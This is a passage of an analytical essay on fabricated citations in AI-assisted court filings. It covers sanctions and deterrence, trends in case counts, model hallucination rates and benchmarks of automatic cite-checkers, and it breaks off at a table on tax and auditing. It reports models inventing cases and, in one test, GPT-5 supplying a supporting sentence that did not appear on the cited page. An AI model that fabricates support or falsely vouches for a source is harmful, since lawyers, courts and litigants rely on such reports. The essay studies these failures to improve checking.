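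OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss Nippon Life's suit, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and that the people who misuse it are responsible. Nippon Life replies that a manufacturer is responsible for its product. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, thinks OpenAI's defense is inconsistent with its praise of ChatGPT for widening access to justice. Those positions are not really contradictory, since a law library widens access without practicing law. But the comparison is limited, because ChatGPT allegedly drafted the motion, which a librarian wouldn't do.

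The case was still pending in October 2026. Even if Nippon Life wins, the ruling may barely address false citations, because the main complaint is that ChatGPT helped reopen a settled dispute. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the underlying problem was design, not hallucination.

Tool makers could help without waiting for a court to find them liable. Free Law Project offers a connector that lets several popular AI assistants search CourtListener. A company that looked up every citation before displaying it would spare its users the easiest check, including users who did not know they needed to make it.

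### Who bears the cost

Defense lawyers object that leniency toward self-represented litigants comes at their clients' expense. Product Law Perspective's *AI assisted pro se litigation* (2026) calls this leniency "a subsidy for AI-enabled abuse" and recommends that courts hold either the litigant or the AI provider accountable. The Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* puts the cost of responding to Dela Torre's filings at $300,000. Brownfield's $500 was one-fourteenth of what the school district's lawyers had sought.

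Judges lose time as well. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* quotes Lee Dunst, a federal magistrate judge in New York, who had to survey the law on lawyers' misuse of AI instead of "resolving a routine matter of civil procedure". Shah and Levy counted docket entries from the first 180 days of self-represented cases and found that by mid-2025 the total per court was 158% above its average before generative AI.

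Better checking would remove only some of this burden. An opponent has to answer a motion even if all its citations are accurate, and sixty accurate motions could cost nearly as much to answer as sixty with a few fake citations. The objection is strongest for invented cases, which the filer could have caught in minutes.

Sharing responsibility may also lead everyone to leave the checking to someone else. Lawyers may stop looking up cases if they know the court's software will do it, and judges may put too much trust in a brief that has passed the software's check. Courts have already let errors through. *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) describes two federal judges who acknowledged in October 2025 that staff had used AI to draft orders containing errors, and that the drafts had skipped the usual review. Trial judges also often ask lawyers to write proposed orders, as happened in *Shahid*.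 An expert quoted in Ars Technica's *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* expects more of these orders to contain fake cases.

Courts can reduce this risk by having software confirm that the cases exist while still requiring the signer to read them. They would need to specify in their rules that passing the automated check is no defense, because a simple lookup would have passed both of the real cases that Moore misused.

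## Whether sanctions make people check

A duty to check helps only if people carry it out, and courts rely mainly on the threat of sanctions to make them. Rodriguez describes Rule 11 as an application of deterrence theory, which assumes that people weigh what a violation would save them against the likely penalty. On this theory, penalties work better when they are more likely, larger and quicker to arrive.

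The theory also assumes that the person is making a choice. Schwartz thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine, so he saw no risk of invented cases when he first used it. A lawyer who knows about hallucinations may also forget to check a draft finished late at night. Sanctions can still reach such people indirectly, because news of them warns lawyers about invented cases and gives firms a reason to set up routines that don't depend on one person's memory.

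### What a lawyer saves by not checking

Suppose again that checking a brief's 40 citations costs $1,200 of a lawyer's time. If the only risk is a $2,500 fine, a lawyer who cares only about money will check only if the chance of paying it is above 1,200 ÷ 2,500, or 48%. But in *ByoPlanet*, a group of Florida cases, a judge ordered a lawyer to pay his opponents $85,567.75 in fees and costs, according to Mealey's *Judge Sanctions Lawyer $85,567.75 For ‘Bad Faith’ After Repeated AI Errors* (2025). With a penalty that large, checking is worthwhile if the chance of paying is above 1.4%.

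But judges will rarely notice that a lawyer skipped the checks unless the brief contains a false citation. At the earlier error rate of 1% per citation, about 33% of unchecked briefs would contain one. Even if judges fined the lawyer every time, a lawyer who skipped the checks would face a 33% chance of a fine, less than the 48% needed to make checking worthwhile. The last two columns below show how often judges would have to penalize a brief with a false citation for checking to be worthwhile. Where the figure is over 100%, the penalty is too small to work even if judges penalized every such brief.

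| Penalty | Break-even chance of paying | If 33% of unchecked briefs have a false citation | If 4% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | 48% | Over 100% | Over 100% |
| $7,500 | 16% | 48% | Over 100% |
| $24,492 | 4.9% | 15% | Over 100% |
| $85,568 | 1.4% | 4% | 36% |

The last column corresponds to an error rate of 0.1% per citation. As models improve, a lawyer who thinks only about sanctions has less reason to check, which could cancel part of the improvement.

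Fines are better at encouraging the cheapest check, which is looking up whether the cited cases exist. Doing this for 40 citations takes about 40 minutes and costs $200, so a $2,500 fine for invented cases makes it worthwhile once the chance of being fined is above 8%. A lawyer responding only to fines might therefore confirm that every case exists without reading any of them.

The calculation leaves out reputation and professional discipline, which may matter more to a lawyer than the fine. In *Wadsworth*, a Wyoming case, Michael Morgan paid $1,000 for signing motions he had not read. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) recounts that in May 2026 a Massachusetts judge refused to let him appear in a case there, citing the Wyoming episode and saying he had not shown he had learned from it. If losing that work cost Morgan or his firm a hypothetical $50,000, a 2.4% risk of that loss would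 alone justify spending $1,200 on checking.

The *ByoPlanet* award covered repeated misconduct in four federal cases, so a lawyer who files one unchecked brief risks less. A court order also doesn't guarantee payment. Sawicki (2025), in *Fla. Atty Missed $36K Fee Deadline Over AI Use, Execs Say*, reports that the lawyer missed a 90-day deadline to pay $36,663 of the fees, and that two of his opponents asked the court to compel him to pay.

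### What judges have imposed

Rodriguez lists the amounts federal judges ordered lawyers to pay under Rule 11 in 41 cases from June 2023 to November 2025. Judges imposed fines in 31 of them. Total fines per case ranged from $250 to $7,500, with a median of $2,000, though one of the two highest totals was only a magistrate judge's recommendation. In eight cases the judge awarded legal fees or costs, sometimes on top of a fine. These awards were mostly larger than the fines, but five were under $6,500. The largest by far was in *ByoPlanet*, followed by $24,492.10 in a Puerto Rican soccer league's suit with at least 55 defective citations.

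Fines in 2026 have stayed in much the same range. The drafters had to pay $250 in *Gentry* and $5,000 in *Lexos*. Some judges have added penalties heavier than the fine, such as the Ninth Circuit's six-month suspensions in *Lnu v. Blanche*. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeals court fined a lawyer and made a bar referral after finding at least 46 hallucinations in the lawyer's filings.

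Judges usually impose a sanction once they formally take up the question. In 45 of the 50 rulings on Rodriguez's longer list, the judge sanctioned the lawyer under Rule 11 or another authority. But he left out cases that ended in a warning and those involving self-represented litigants, whom judges often treat more gently. The law firm Ropes & Gray, which tracks court rulings on AI, describes *Button v. McCawley*, a December 2025 case in which self-represented plaintiffs cited many invented cases. The magistrate judge recommended no sanction because it was their first violation, and warned them to be accurate in future.

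Many fabricated citations may go unnoticed, so nobody knows the overall chance of a penalty. This makes it hard for a lawyer to do the calculation above.

### *Johnson v. Dunn*

Judge Anna Manasco of the Northern District of Alabama made the best-known criticism of fines in July 2025. Three Butler Snow lawyers defending the state's former corrections commissioner had filed two motions containing five citations that ChatGPT made up. ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* quotes her as saying that such conduct calls for much more than the "reprimands and modest fines" that had become common.

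Manasco removed the three lawyers from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the bar. She also required them to give the ruling to their current clients, opposing lawyers and the judges in all their pending cases. She wrote, in a passage that Legal AI Governance quotes, that if fines and embarrassment deterred people, "there would not be so many cases to cite".

She could not use Rule 11 because the motions concerned discovery. She also found that the discovery rules gave her no basis for punishing false statements of law in those motions. This strengthens Gunder's objection that Rule 11 excludes discovery.

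Her argument about deterrence is weaker than it sounds because all the cases she could cite involved people whom earlier fines had failed to deter. Lawyers who started checking their citations after reading about *Mata* did not produce any rulings. More people were also using AI, so the number of cases could have risen even while each user became more careful. If 1,000 lawyers each have a 2% chance of filing a fake citation, about 20 will do so. If the number of lawyers grows to 5,000 and the chance falls to 1%, about 50 will.

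Manasco had a better reason in the facts of her own case. Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reports that she pointed to the firm's repeated internal warnings and its AI policies. Since June 2023, the firm had required lawyers to get written approval before using such tools and to verify the results, so these lawyers had little excuse for not knowing the risk. Her decision not to sanction the firm gives other firms a reason to adopt such policies, although Butler Snow's did not prevent the mistake.

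The episode still must have cost Butler Snow many times the median fine. The firm paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to check its filings in 40 federal cases in Alabama and the Eleventh Circuit. A team of 28 lawyers went through more than 2,400 citations and found no other fabrications.

EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* takes the opposite view from that of *Johnson v. Dunn* and argues for calibrated sanctions that judges would choose using a repeatable framework. Deterrence theory partly supports both sides. A severe penalty makes up for a low chance of detection, but a lawyer also needs some idea of what the penalty will be. The same mistake might now lead to a warning, a $1,000 fine or removal from the case.

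Even severe sanctions do not make everyone check. Eight months after Manasco's ruling, a lawyer named May admitted that ChatGPT, another AI product called OpenCase, or both had made up quotations in his brief. The order in *State National v. Dimon Treadwell USA* (2026) quotes him blaming a "lack of diligence" and cites *Johnson v. Dunn* on the need for an equally serious sanction.

### People who carry on after someone notices

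James Martin Paul, the lawyer in *ByoPlanet International, LLC v. Johansson* (US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), did not behave as deterrence theory predicts. He filed eight related cases in state and federal courts and admitted that in all of them he had used AI without checking the output. A paralegal drafted the papers with ChatGPT, and Paul then "tweaked" them and assumed that the paralegal had checked the citations.

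On April 25, 2025, an opponent told the court that one of Paul's complaints did not cite a single case correctly. Paul later agreed that he was on notice from that day. Someone was now almost certain to check his next citations, yet he included fabricated cases or quotations in about a dozen more filings. In one of them he answered the objection about fake cases by citing another fake case that supposedly held that courts do not dismiss claims over citation errors. His response to the judge's show-cause order contained two more false quotations.

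Paul blamed time pressure for one of these filings, but he had submitted it 13 days early. Judge Leibowitz found bad faith, dismissed the four federal cases and awarded fees. Paul made most of his known errors in the 12 or so weeks between the opponent's first complaint and that ruling. An early order to verify every citation might have prevented more of these errors than a larger penalty at the end.

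Leibowitz also required Paul to attach the ruling to any complaint he files in that court for two years. This could work even if Paul never weighs the risk of another penalty, because it gives the next judge and opponent a reason to check his citations.

Other lawyers have also continued after a warning. Masnick (2026) describes lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an advocacy group, who replaced a brief containing fake cases with a "corrected" one that contained more. In an Indiana case on Rodriguez's list, *HoosierVac*, a lawyer cited invented cases in three separate briefs. The judge fined him $6,000 and wrote that penalties on other lawyers "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent". Another judge had warned Hersh before *Fletcher*.

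These examples are better evidence that warnings fail than that sanctions fail. Paul and the Indiana lawyer produced their fake citations before the judge punished them, and Hersh had received only a warning. Repeat offenders also attract more attention than lawyers who paid a fine and never reoffended. To measure how many people reoffend, researchers would have to check the later filings of everyone a court has sanctioned, including filings nobody complained about.

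### Whether the number of cases is falling

The best-known count comes from Charlotin, who had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin told Robert he did not think there were "that many cases, all things considered", and he largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline.

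Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, came to a different conclusion in June. They had found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations and wrote that the number was growing steadily. They took this as evidence that better models and well-publicized sanctions would not solve the problem.

The two accounts disagree partly because they cover different periods, and each may be right about its own. If Charlotin's quarterly figures cover the same cases as his total, 1,390 of the 2,334 date from 2026 and 944 from all earlier years, so the number of cases must have grown very fast before it began to fall. A paper published in June could capture that growth but little of the decline.

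The two counts are not independent, because the Princeton researchers merged their own data with Charlotin's. They also plotted a running total, which would have risen even if courts had found 100 cases in one month and 50 in the next. A graph of new filings per month would have been a better test.

Charlotin counts decisions, which come later than the filings they concern. In *Mata* the ruling came almost four months after the brief, so some of his third-quarter decisions probably concern papers filed in the spring. He also needs time to find each decision through referrals, searches and automated tools. The fourth-quarter count of 117 is especially incomplete. It would reach about 200 by the end of December at the same pace, but late discoveries could raise it well above that. The earlier fall from 462 to 376 is more informative because he has had longer to find those cases, although late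 additions could still narrow it.

The number of cases will rise if more judges and opponents look up citations, even if lawyers file no more fakes. It will fall if judges get tired of writing about fake citations and just strike them.

The errors may also be getting harder to notice, as Elrod observed in *Fletcher*. If a model stops inventing cases but still misdescribes real ones, there will be fewer decisions even if lawyers check no more than before. The Delaware brief that Brinsa describes would have been even harder to catch if nobody had seen the version with the invented quotations.

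Trackers can also count cases that don't belong. On December 4, 2026, Nebraska's highest court referred a lawyer for discipline over two fictitious citations. She denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief, and the court did not decide where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) notes that a different tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, still listed the case as an AI incident. A few such mistakes would not explain a fall of 86 cases between two quarters, but they make small changes hard to interpret.

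The decline is probably real for invented cases, since it came while more lawyers were using AI, but it doesn't show that people are checking more. Error rates did not fall steadily in the Princeton researchers' tests of ChatGPT models, which seems to contradict Charlotin's explanation. But those tests ended with a model from late 2025, so they can't rule out later improvements. Sanctions may have contributed by raising awareness, which Charlotin has also mentioned, though the counts alone can't show how much.

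### How to tell deterrence from better tools

One way to separate the effect of a certification rule from that of better models is to compare courts before and after one of them adopts the rule. Better models reach lawyers everywhere at about the same time, so they should reduce fake citations in all the courts. If fake citations fall further in the court with the new rule, the rule is probably part of the reason.

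The Tenth Circuit's rule will allow such a test from January 2027. Researchers could randomly sample briefs filed there in the year before and the year after, and do the same in courts that don't require a certificate, such as the Fifth Circuit, which rejected a requirement in 2024. They would check every citation themselves rather than rely on judges to notice errors. They would also need to read the cited cases, or they could mistake a shift to subtler errors for success.

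If 4% of briefs contain a fake citation and the rule halves that to 2%, researchers would need roughly 1,100 briefs from before the rule and 1,100 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. They would need more to allow for the comparison courts. Lawyers who work in several circuits would also make the difference between courts harder to detect if they took their new habits with them.

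It is unclear whether anyone has published a comparison of courts before and after a rule. Rodriguez collected rulings but did not make this comparison, and the three rules adopted in 2026 are too new for long-term results. Some judges' standing orders are older and could provide an earlier test. But judges may adopt an order because they have just seen several fake citations, and the number might have fallen afterwards even without the order.

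A certification rule also reminds people to check, in addition to threatening a penalty. To study sanctions alone, researchers could look at briefs filed just before and after a judge punishes a local lawyer, again using other courts for comparison. They could also compare the citations models produce with the ones lawyers file. If models invent 2% of citations in realistic drafting tests but only 0.2% of citations in AI-assisted briefs are invented, people or their software must be removing about nine out of ten invented citations. That would measure checking directly, though the tests would have to resemble the way lawyers use the tools.

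### Whether lawyers are abandoning useful tools

Harsh sanctions could also frighten lawyers away from tools that would help their clients. There is little sign of this so far. Rodriguez cites a 2025 survey in which 54% of lawyers at private US firms used generative AI for at least one purpose at work. Hicks cites a Law360 Pulse survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students who work at firms over the summer) said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

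Those students do not usually sign court papers, and "at work" could mean drafting emails. An experienced litigator may use AI every day and still avoid it for briefs after reading about *Johnson v. Dunn*. Surveys that measure only whether lawyers use AI would miss that. It would be better to ask lawyers which tasks they have stopped using it for, much as the researchers in 1991 asked lawyers whether Rule 11 had led them to turn down cases.

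Some people, including Brownfield and the lead firm in *Lexos*, have ruled out using generative models for court papers. A ban might be sensible for a firm that can't check the output reliably, although it did not protect the *Lexos* firm from a co-counsel's citations.

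## Whether checking catches the errors that models make

Even if sanctions led every signer to check a generated brief before filing it, some errors would still get through, because people and software both miss things, and models' mistakes are now often harder to spot than the invented cases in *Mata*.

### How often models invent citations

The most often quoted figures are old. In 2024 Dahl and colleagues asked public chatbots questions about federal court cases and found hallucination rates from 58% for ChatGPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). For legal research products, the ABA's ethics committee cited a rate of 17% to 33% from a 2024 Stanford study. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that the study appears to cover older versions of those products. Newer versions still make mistakes, as in *Farris*, where the lawyer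 apparently used CoCounsel after August 2025.

The most useful recent figures come from Liu and colleagues, who gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight ChatGPT models. Each model had been the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The researchers based the tasks on real filings that contained invented citations, reconstructing the requests that might have produced them. One such request was to draft an objection after a magistrate judge recommended denying a fee waiver. The researchers looked up more than 8,000 of the citations the models produced in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed, or if the name belonged to one case and the volume and page to another.

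The GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025, and that difference is too large to be due to chance. If errors were independent, a brief with 40 citations would have a 39% chance of containing at least one fake at the 1.23% rate and a 93% chance at the 6.57% rate.

It is not clear why the rate rose. Newer models cite more cases per document, and the cases are less famous, which probably makes them easier to get wrong. But the GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases and still had the lowest rate, so obscurity can't be the whole explanation.

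These rates may be too high for ordinary legal work, because the tasks came from filings already known to contain errors and the models were the free default versions. The rates also leave out some errors, since a citation to a real case counted as correct even when the case did not support the claim.

Models also seem to do worse with cases than with statutes. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) tested three older models, o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. A law graduate compared their answers with the sources and found that the models had misstated or invented 66.9% of the precedents they mentioned, compared with 14.8% of the statutes. Models can also get statutes wrong because statutes change. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), an August study of Indian law, models had particular trouble with recent amendments, and the rate of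 errors they made with high confidence peaked at 31.7%.

Nobody seems to have published a test of how often the flagship models released in late 2026 invent citations, with or without a search tool. Charlotin may be right that better models explain the fall in court cases, but nobody appears to have measured this directly. A search tool should prevent most invented cases if the software looks up each citation before displaying it, but it does less to ensure that the case supports the claim. The products in the Stanford study retrieved real documents before answering and still got many answers wrong.

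### Errors that survive a database search

Courts already find many real authorities cited for propositions they do not support. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports such citations in 933 of the 2,203 matters (42%) that Charlotin's database listed on October 19, 2026. The true share is probably higher. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) observes that courts recognize a fake case or quotation more readily than a misstatement of what a real case held.

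A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described how the AI assistants in Westlaw and Lexis can misstate real cases. When asked whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense, the assistant might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a case that allows it under certain conditions. A lawyer who opens the case finds that it does not support that claim. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) describes polished briefs in which every case is real but no lawyer seems to have thought about the argument.

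Search tools help explain this shift. A model that retrieves real cases on the right topic is less likely to invent one, but it can still overstate what the court decided. The reviewer then loses the easiest warning sign, a citation to a case that doesn't exist.

Even reading the source may not be enough to catch an error. In the appeal-deadline example from Taranukhin and Shwartz, the model's answer matches the cited rule and would have been right if the opponent had been a private company. To catch the error, the reviewer has to remember that the opponent was a federal agency and read on to the next part of the rule.

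Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote 18 sample answers to six questions of this kind and paired each important claim with its source, which gave 42 pairs. They often found partial support, where the source backed a general statement such as "ordinary civil appeals are due in 30 days" but not the advice based on it. They designed the questions to produce such errors, so the exercise can't show how common they are.

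### What human reviewers miss

No published trial seems to have planted errors in generated briefs and counted how many practicing lawyers catch. The closest test is a small exercise in *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026), a study of automatic checkers. Three legal analysts with litigation experience judged whether citations supported the text around them. The set included 23 citations from court opinions and 23 from briefs, some of which Verma had altered. The analysts' answers matched the expected ones for 88% of the citations from opinions and 84% of those from briefs. The analysts knew to look for bad citations, which a lawyer skimming a colleague's draft may not. Some mismatches may not be mistakes, since an altered citation can still happen to support the claim.

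The larger experiments involve the general public. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave ran three experiments in which 1,372 people solved puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot, and did so more than half the time. The researchers had secretly set it to give either the correct answer or a false one. In the first experiment, participants with access to the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Consulting it also made people more confident, even after it had misled them.

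Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* describes a lawyer who showed that kind of confidence. When her opponent asked the court to dismiss her case because she had relied on fabricated authorities, she accused him of incompetence for failing to find them.

Shaw and Nave also tested time pressure and rewards. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, half of the 485 people in the second experiment had only 30 seconds per puzzle. People were less accurate under the time limit, and a faulty chatbot lowered accuracy whether or not there was a limit. In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants got 20 cents for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right. This made them less likely to accept false answers, but many still did. This suggests that a reason to be careful,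 such as the threat of sanctions, improves checking but doesn't make it reliable.

Warnings may work only for the error they mention. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a Boston University experiment in which researchers told students that ChatGPT often summarizes academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex math. Students warned about summaries verified them more often, but the warning about math had no significant effect. Some students said they already trusted the model's math, and others blamed the time limit. Lawyers who have heard many warnings about invented cases may likewise check that every case exists but trust the model's description of what the court held.

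Encountering a fabricated citation might do more than a warning to make people check. The Indian study also surveyed 380 law students, and those who had come across a fabricated citation reported verifying more often. But the survey relied on self-reports, and careful students are also more likely to notice a fabrication in the first place.

Fluent writing makes errors harder to see. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to overlook factual mistakes when the text read well and contained citations, and over time they became more willing to accept speculation as "good enough". Lawyers are used to treating a clumsy sentence or a missing citation as a sign of careless research, but generated text rarely has either.

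There is less direct evidence about the effect of past accuracy. Restrepo and colleagues warn about trusting a tool after a run of sound analysis, but they did not base this warning on tests of human readers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. Researchers have found this bias in aviation and medical diagnosis, and its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

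Unlike the people in most of these experiments, lawyers know the subject, can open the source, and may lose their license over a serious mistake. They probably catch more errors than participants who were paid 20 cents to solve puzzles. How many more is unknown, but a trial to find out would not be hard to run. Researchers could give lawyers a brief with a few planted errors of each kind, vary the deadline, and tell some of them that the tool had been right in the past.

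### How well automatic checkers work

Liu and colleagues also built the most detailed test of software that checks citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before generative models were in wide use, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements that older models had written about what cases held, and checked each one by hand. The full set contains 4,499 citations, and 1,107 of them have one of five kinds of error.

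The planted nonexistent cases cite series of law reports that do not exist, which makes them easier to catch than *Varghese*. For subtler errors, the researchers replaced a word or two in quotations with synonyms and changed page numbers to another page of the same decision.

They then ran the checkers on 390 of the 1,300 items. GPT-5 and four other models could search CourtListener and the web, open decisions and keep notes, for up to 30 steps per excerpt. The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own software for running the model as an agent. The two best systems had different strengths:

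| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent cases caught | 100% | 94% |
| Mismatched names and citations caught | 100% | 84% |
| Altered quotations caught | 95% | 72% |
| Misstated holdings caught | 83% | 66% |
| Wrong page numbers caught | 53% | 4% |
| All errors caught | 84% | 63% |
| Warnings that were correct | 41% | 76% |

GPT-5 missed fewer errors, but most of its warnings were false. Access to databases made a large difference. Without it, GPT-5 caught only 58% of errors.

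False alarms often involved real cases that were missing from the free database. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find, many of them with numbers that only Westlaw or Lexis uses. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these as fake, GPT-5 flagged 25% and Claude about 11%. These rates support the concern about courts rejecting papers automatically.

The test differed from real filings in two ways that affect how its scores carry over. About a quarter of its citations contained an error, far more than in most briefs, so a larger share of a checker's warnings would normally be false. The excerpts were also short, usually with two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. Even on these excerpts, GPT-5 ran out of steps 30% of the time, and it sometimes stopped before examining every citation.

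The checkers were still useful on human work. They found more than ten slips in the original briefs that the lawyers had missed, such as a citation to volume 216 that should have been 276.

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results on page numbers to gaps in free databases, which often lack the official pagination. Verma's study suggests that this is only part of the problem. Verma gave the models the text of the cited page and asked whether it supported the claim. Verma had replaced some of the citations with citations to a different case, and had changed only the page in others.

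The 14 model setups, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, caught 93% to 100% of citations swapped for an unrelated case. They caught only 37% to 61% of wrong page numbers in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. A wrong page number is often harmless, but catching one is a good test of whether a model compares the claim with the text or just recognizes the topic.

The models' explanations were less reliable than their scores suggested. One passage quoted a decision about Donald Trump's casinos for the idea that courts must read statements in context. Verma changed the cited page to one about competition among hotels in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supplied a supporting sentence that was not on the page. It gave similar false assurances in about two-thirds of the GPT-5 misses that Verma examined. A lawyer who read the explanation but not the page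 would have been more confident in a wrong citation.

When told to look for the exact words, the models caught more bad citations but also wrongly flagged more good ones. Suppose a brief has 40 citations and one points to the wrong page. On Verma's figures for briefs, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning would have an 82% chance of catching the error and would wrongly flag about six good citations. With the stricter instructions, the chance rises to 89% and the false alarms to about eight. Opening about nine flagged pages is much less work than opening all 40, but a lawyer who opens only those will still miss the error about one time in nine.

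Models do better when they are given the whole decision. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested seven models on 3,396 short descriptions, most of them deliberately wrong, of New York appeals decisions. The best model, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time, although the researchers had also used it to help build the test. Overall, the seven models accepted 4.3% of the descriptions that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of those it didn't support. Missing support is probably harder to detect because a model has to check the entire decision to establish it, while a single sentence can be enough to show a contradiction.

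Some of those mistakes are debatable. One description said that an appeal involved leaving the scene of an injury accident. The researchers marked the description as unsupported because the decision mentioned only the section number of the traffic law that makes leaving the scene a crime, but many lawyers would call it a fair paraphrase.

### When no authority fits

A lawyer researching a weak argument may be looking for a case that does not exist. Schwartz was doing this when he asked ChatGPT for decisions on tolling, and the right answer was that there were none. Demir's October 2026 study tested whether models can give that answer.

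The study used passages from court opinions that cite a case and then state its holding in parentheses. Demir removed the holding and asked each model to choose it from five options or select "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, the correct holding was not among the five. Six generative models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those passages. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so least often and GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model, most often.

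Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option and write no text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding only 30% of the time. But it declined to answer for 26% of the passages that did have a correct option, compared with 4% for Gemini. Lawyers using a tool that declines this often would have to look up many answers it could have given them.

Combining two models worked better. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model called pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of all passages to 9.4%, while unnecessary referrals to a human rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The combination avoids 9.0 wrong citations for every 9.7 extra referrals, so it is worthwhile if a wrong citation costs at least 1.1 times as much as a referral. If a lawyer's check costs $30, as in the earlier example, a wrong citation would have to cost at least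 about $32, and almost any false citation in a court paper would cost more than that.

These error rates are probably higher than a lawyer would see with a good research tool. Demir used mostly inexpensive models on low reasoning settings, and the models could not run searches or read the cited case. But the tendency of models to pick the closest available authority when none is right carries over to better tools, so a tool that always finds an authority deserves suspicion.

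### Whether a second model's check counts as inquiry

Two court statements about cite-checking from the spring of 2026 are compatible, although they seem to conflict. In *Dec v. Mullin*, the Seventh Circuit addressed the accuracy of citations and quotations, reminding lawyers that they can submit an entire brief to Westlaw or LexisNexis to check its citations. Three weeks later, in *Williams v. Honl*, the Oregon Court of Appeals objected to lawyers who do nothing beyond that check. It wrote that generating a brief with AI and "then simply cite-checking" it "bears no resemblance to the competent practice of law". *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient* (Berman, 2026) sets the two passages side by side.

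*Park*, the Tenth Circuit's certificate and California's new statute all require a person to do the reading or checking, so even perfect software would not satisfy them. Where a judge has only the words "reasonable under the circumstances" to apply, whether software checking is enough should depend on which of the five checks the software performed.

Software should be enough to confirm that a case exists, provided it looks up each citation in a database and the signer follows up by hand on every case it can't find. A chatbot's assurance isn't enough unless it rests on such a lookup, as Schwartz discovered with *Varghese*. Asking the same model twice is not much better. Of the 300 older model-written holdings in the Princeton benchmark, 115 had originally passed as sound because the model gave consistent answers. When the researchers checked all 300 in Westlaw, only 42 were correct, so at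 least 73 of those 115 were wrong.

Software should also be enough to check quotations, if it searches the decision for the exact words and shows where they appear. This is ordinary text matching, and using a generative model for it adds little and risks an invented match.

Lawyers already rely on citators to check whether a case is still good law, and a model is not yet a good substitute. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a small November study, asked models whether documents were current. When given an incomplete record of updates, several models relied on it and missed outdated documents they had caught from the text alone. After a warning that the record was incomplete, three of them again caught most of these documents, but their false alarms also returned.

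A model's check should not replace reading the source to determine whether it supports a claim. GPT-5 caught 83% of misstated holdings. At that rate, if a brief contains two, there is about a 31% chance that the checker will miss at least one, which is a poor result for the kind of error most likely to mislead a judge. The lawyer can still use the checker to decide what to read most carefully. A second model from a different company is particularly useful for this, because models often fail on different items. In the New York test, 290 descriptions were misjudged by at least three of the seven models, but only eight were misjudged by all seven.

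The checker should also give a verdict on every citation, with the passage it relied on, because silence is hard to interpret. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), eight models acted as judges in cases where a lawyer's argument contained a planted legal error. They adopted the error in 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, but explicitly corrected it in only 9%. When the instructions spelled out the duty to correct errors, the correction rate rose to 25% overall, and from 53% to 84% for Claude Opus 5. A lawyer who took silence as approval would often have left the error in the brief.

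None of these benchmarks tests the fifth check, which is whether a brief describes the case's own record accurately. A model can help find the relevant page of a deposition, and the signer can then read it. For a claim that something never happened, the signer needs some evidence that the model would have found a counterexample if one existed. For example, if the claim is that no email warned management, the signer could hide a few known warnings among the emails and see whether the model reports them.

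## Whether the standard works in tax, securities and auditing

Avianca's lawyers exposed the invented cases in *Mata* within two weeks because their client stood to gain from it. A tax return or a consultant's report may never have a reader like that. Rule 11 depends on five features of litigation:

- an identified signer, who answers for the paper
- claims that a reader can compare with a record, such as published decisions
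- an opponent with a motive to check
- a judge who can penalize the signer
- time to check before filing

Tax, securities and auditing each have some of these features, and each has its own rules about when a professional may rely on someone else's information.

| | Tax returns | Securities offerings | Audits of public companies |
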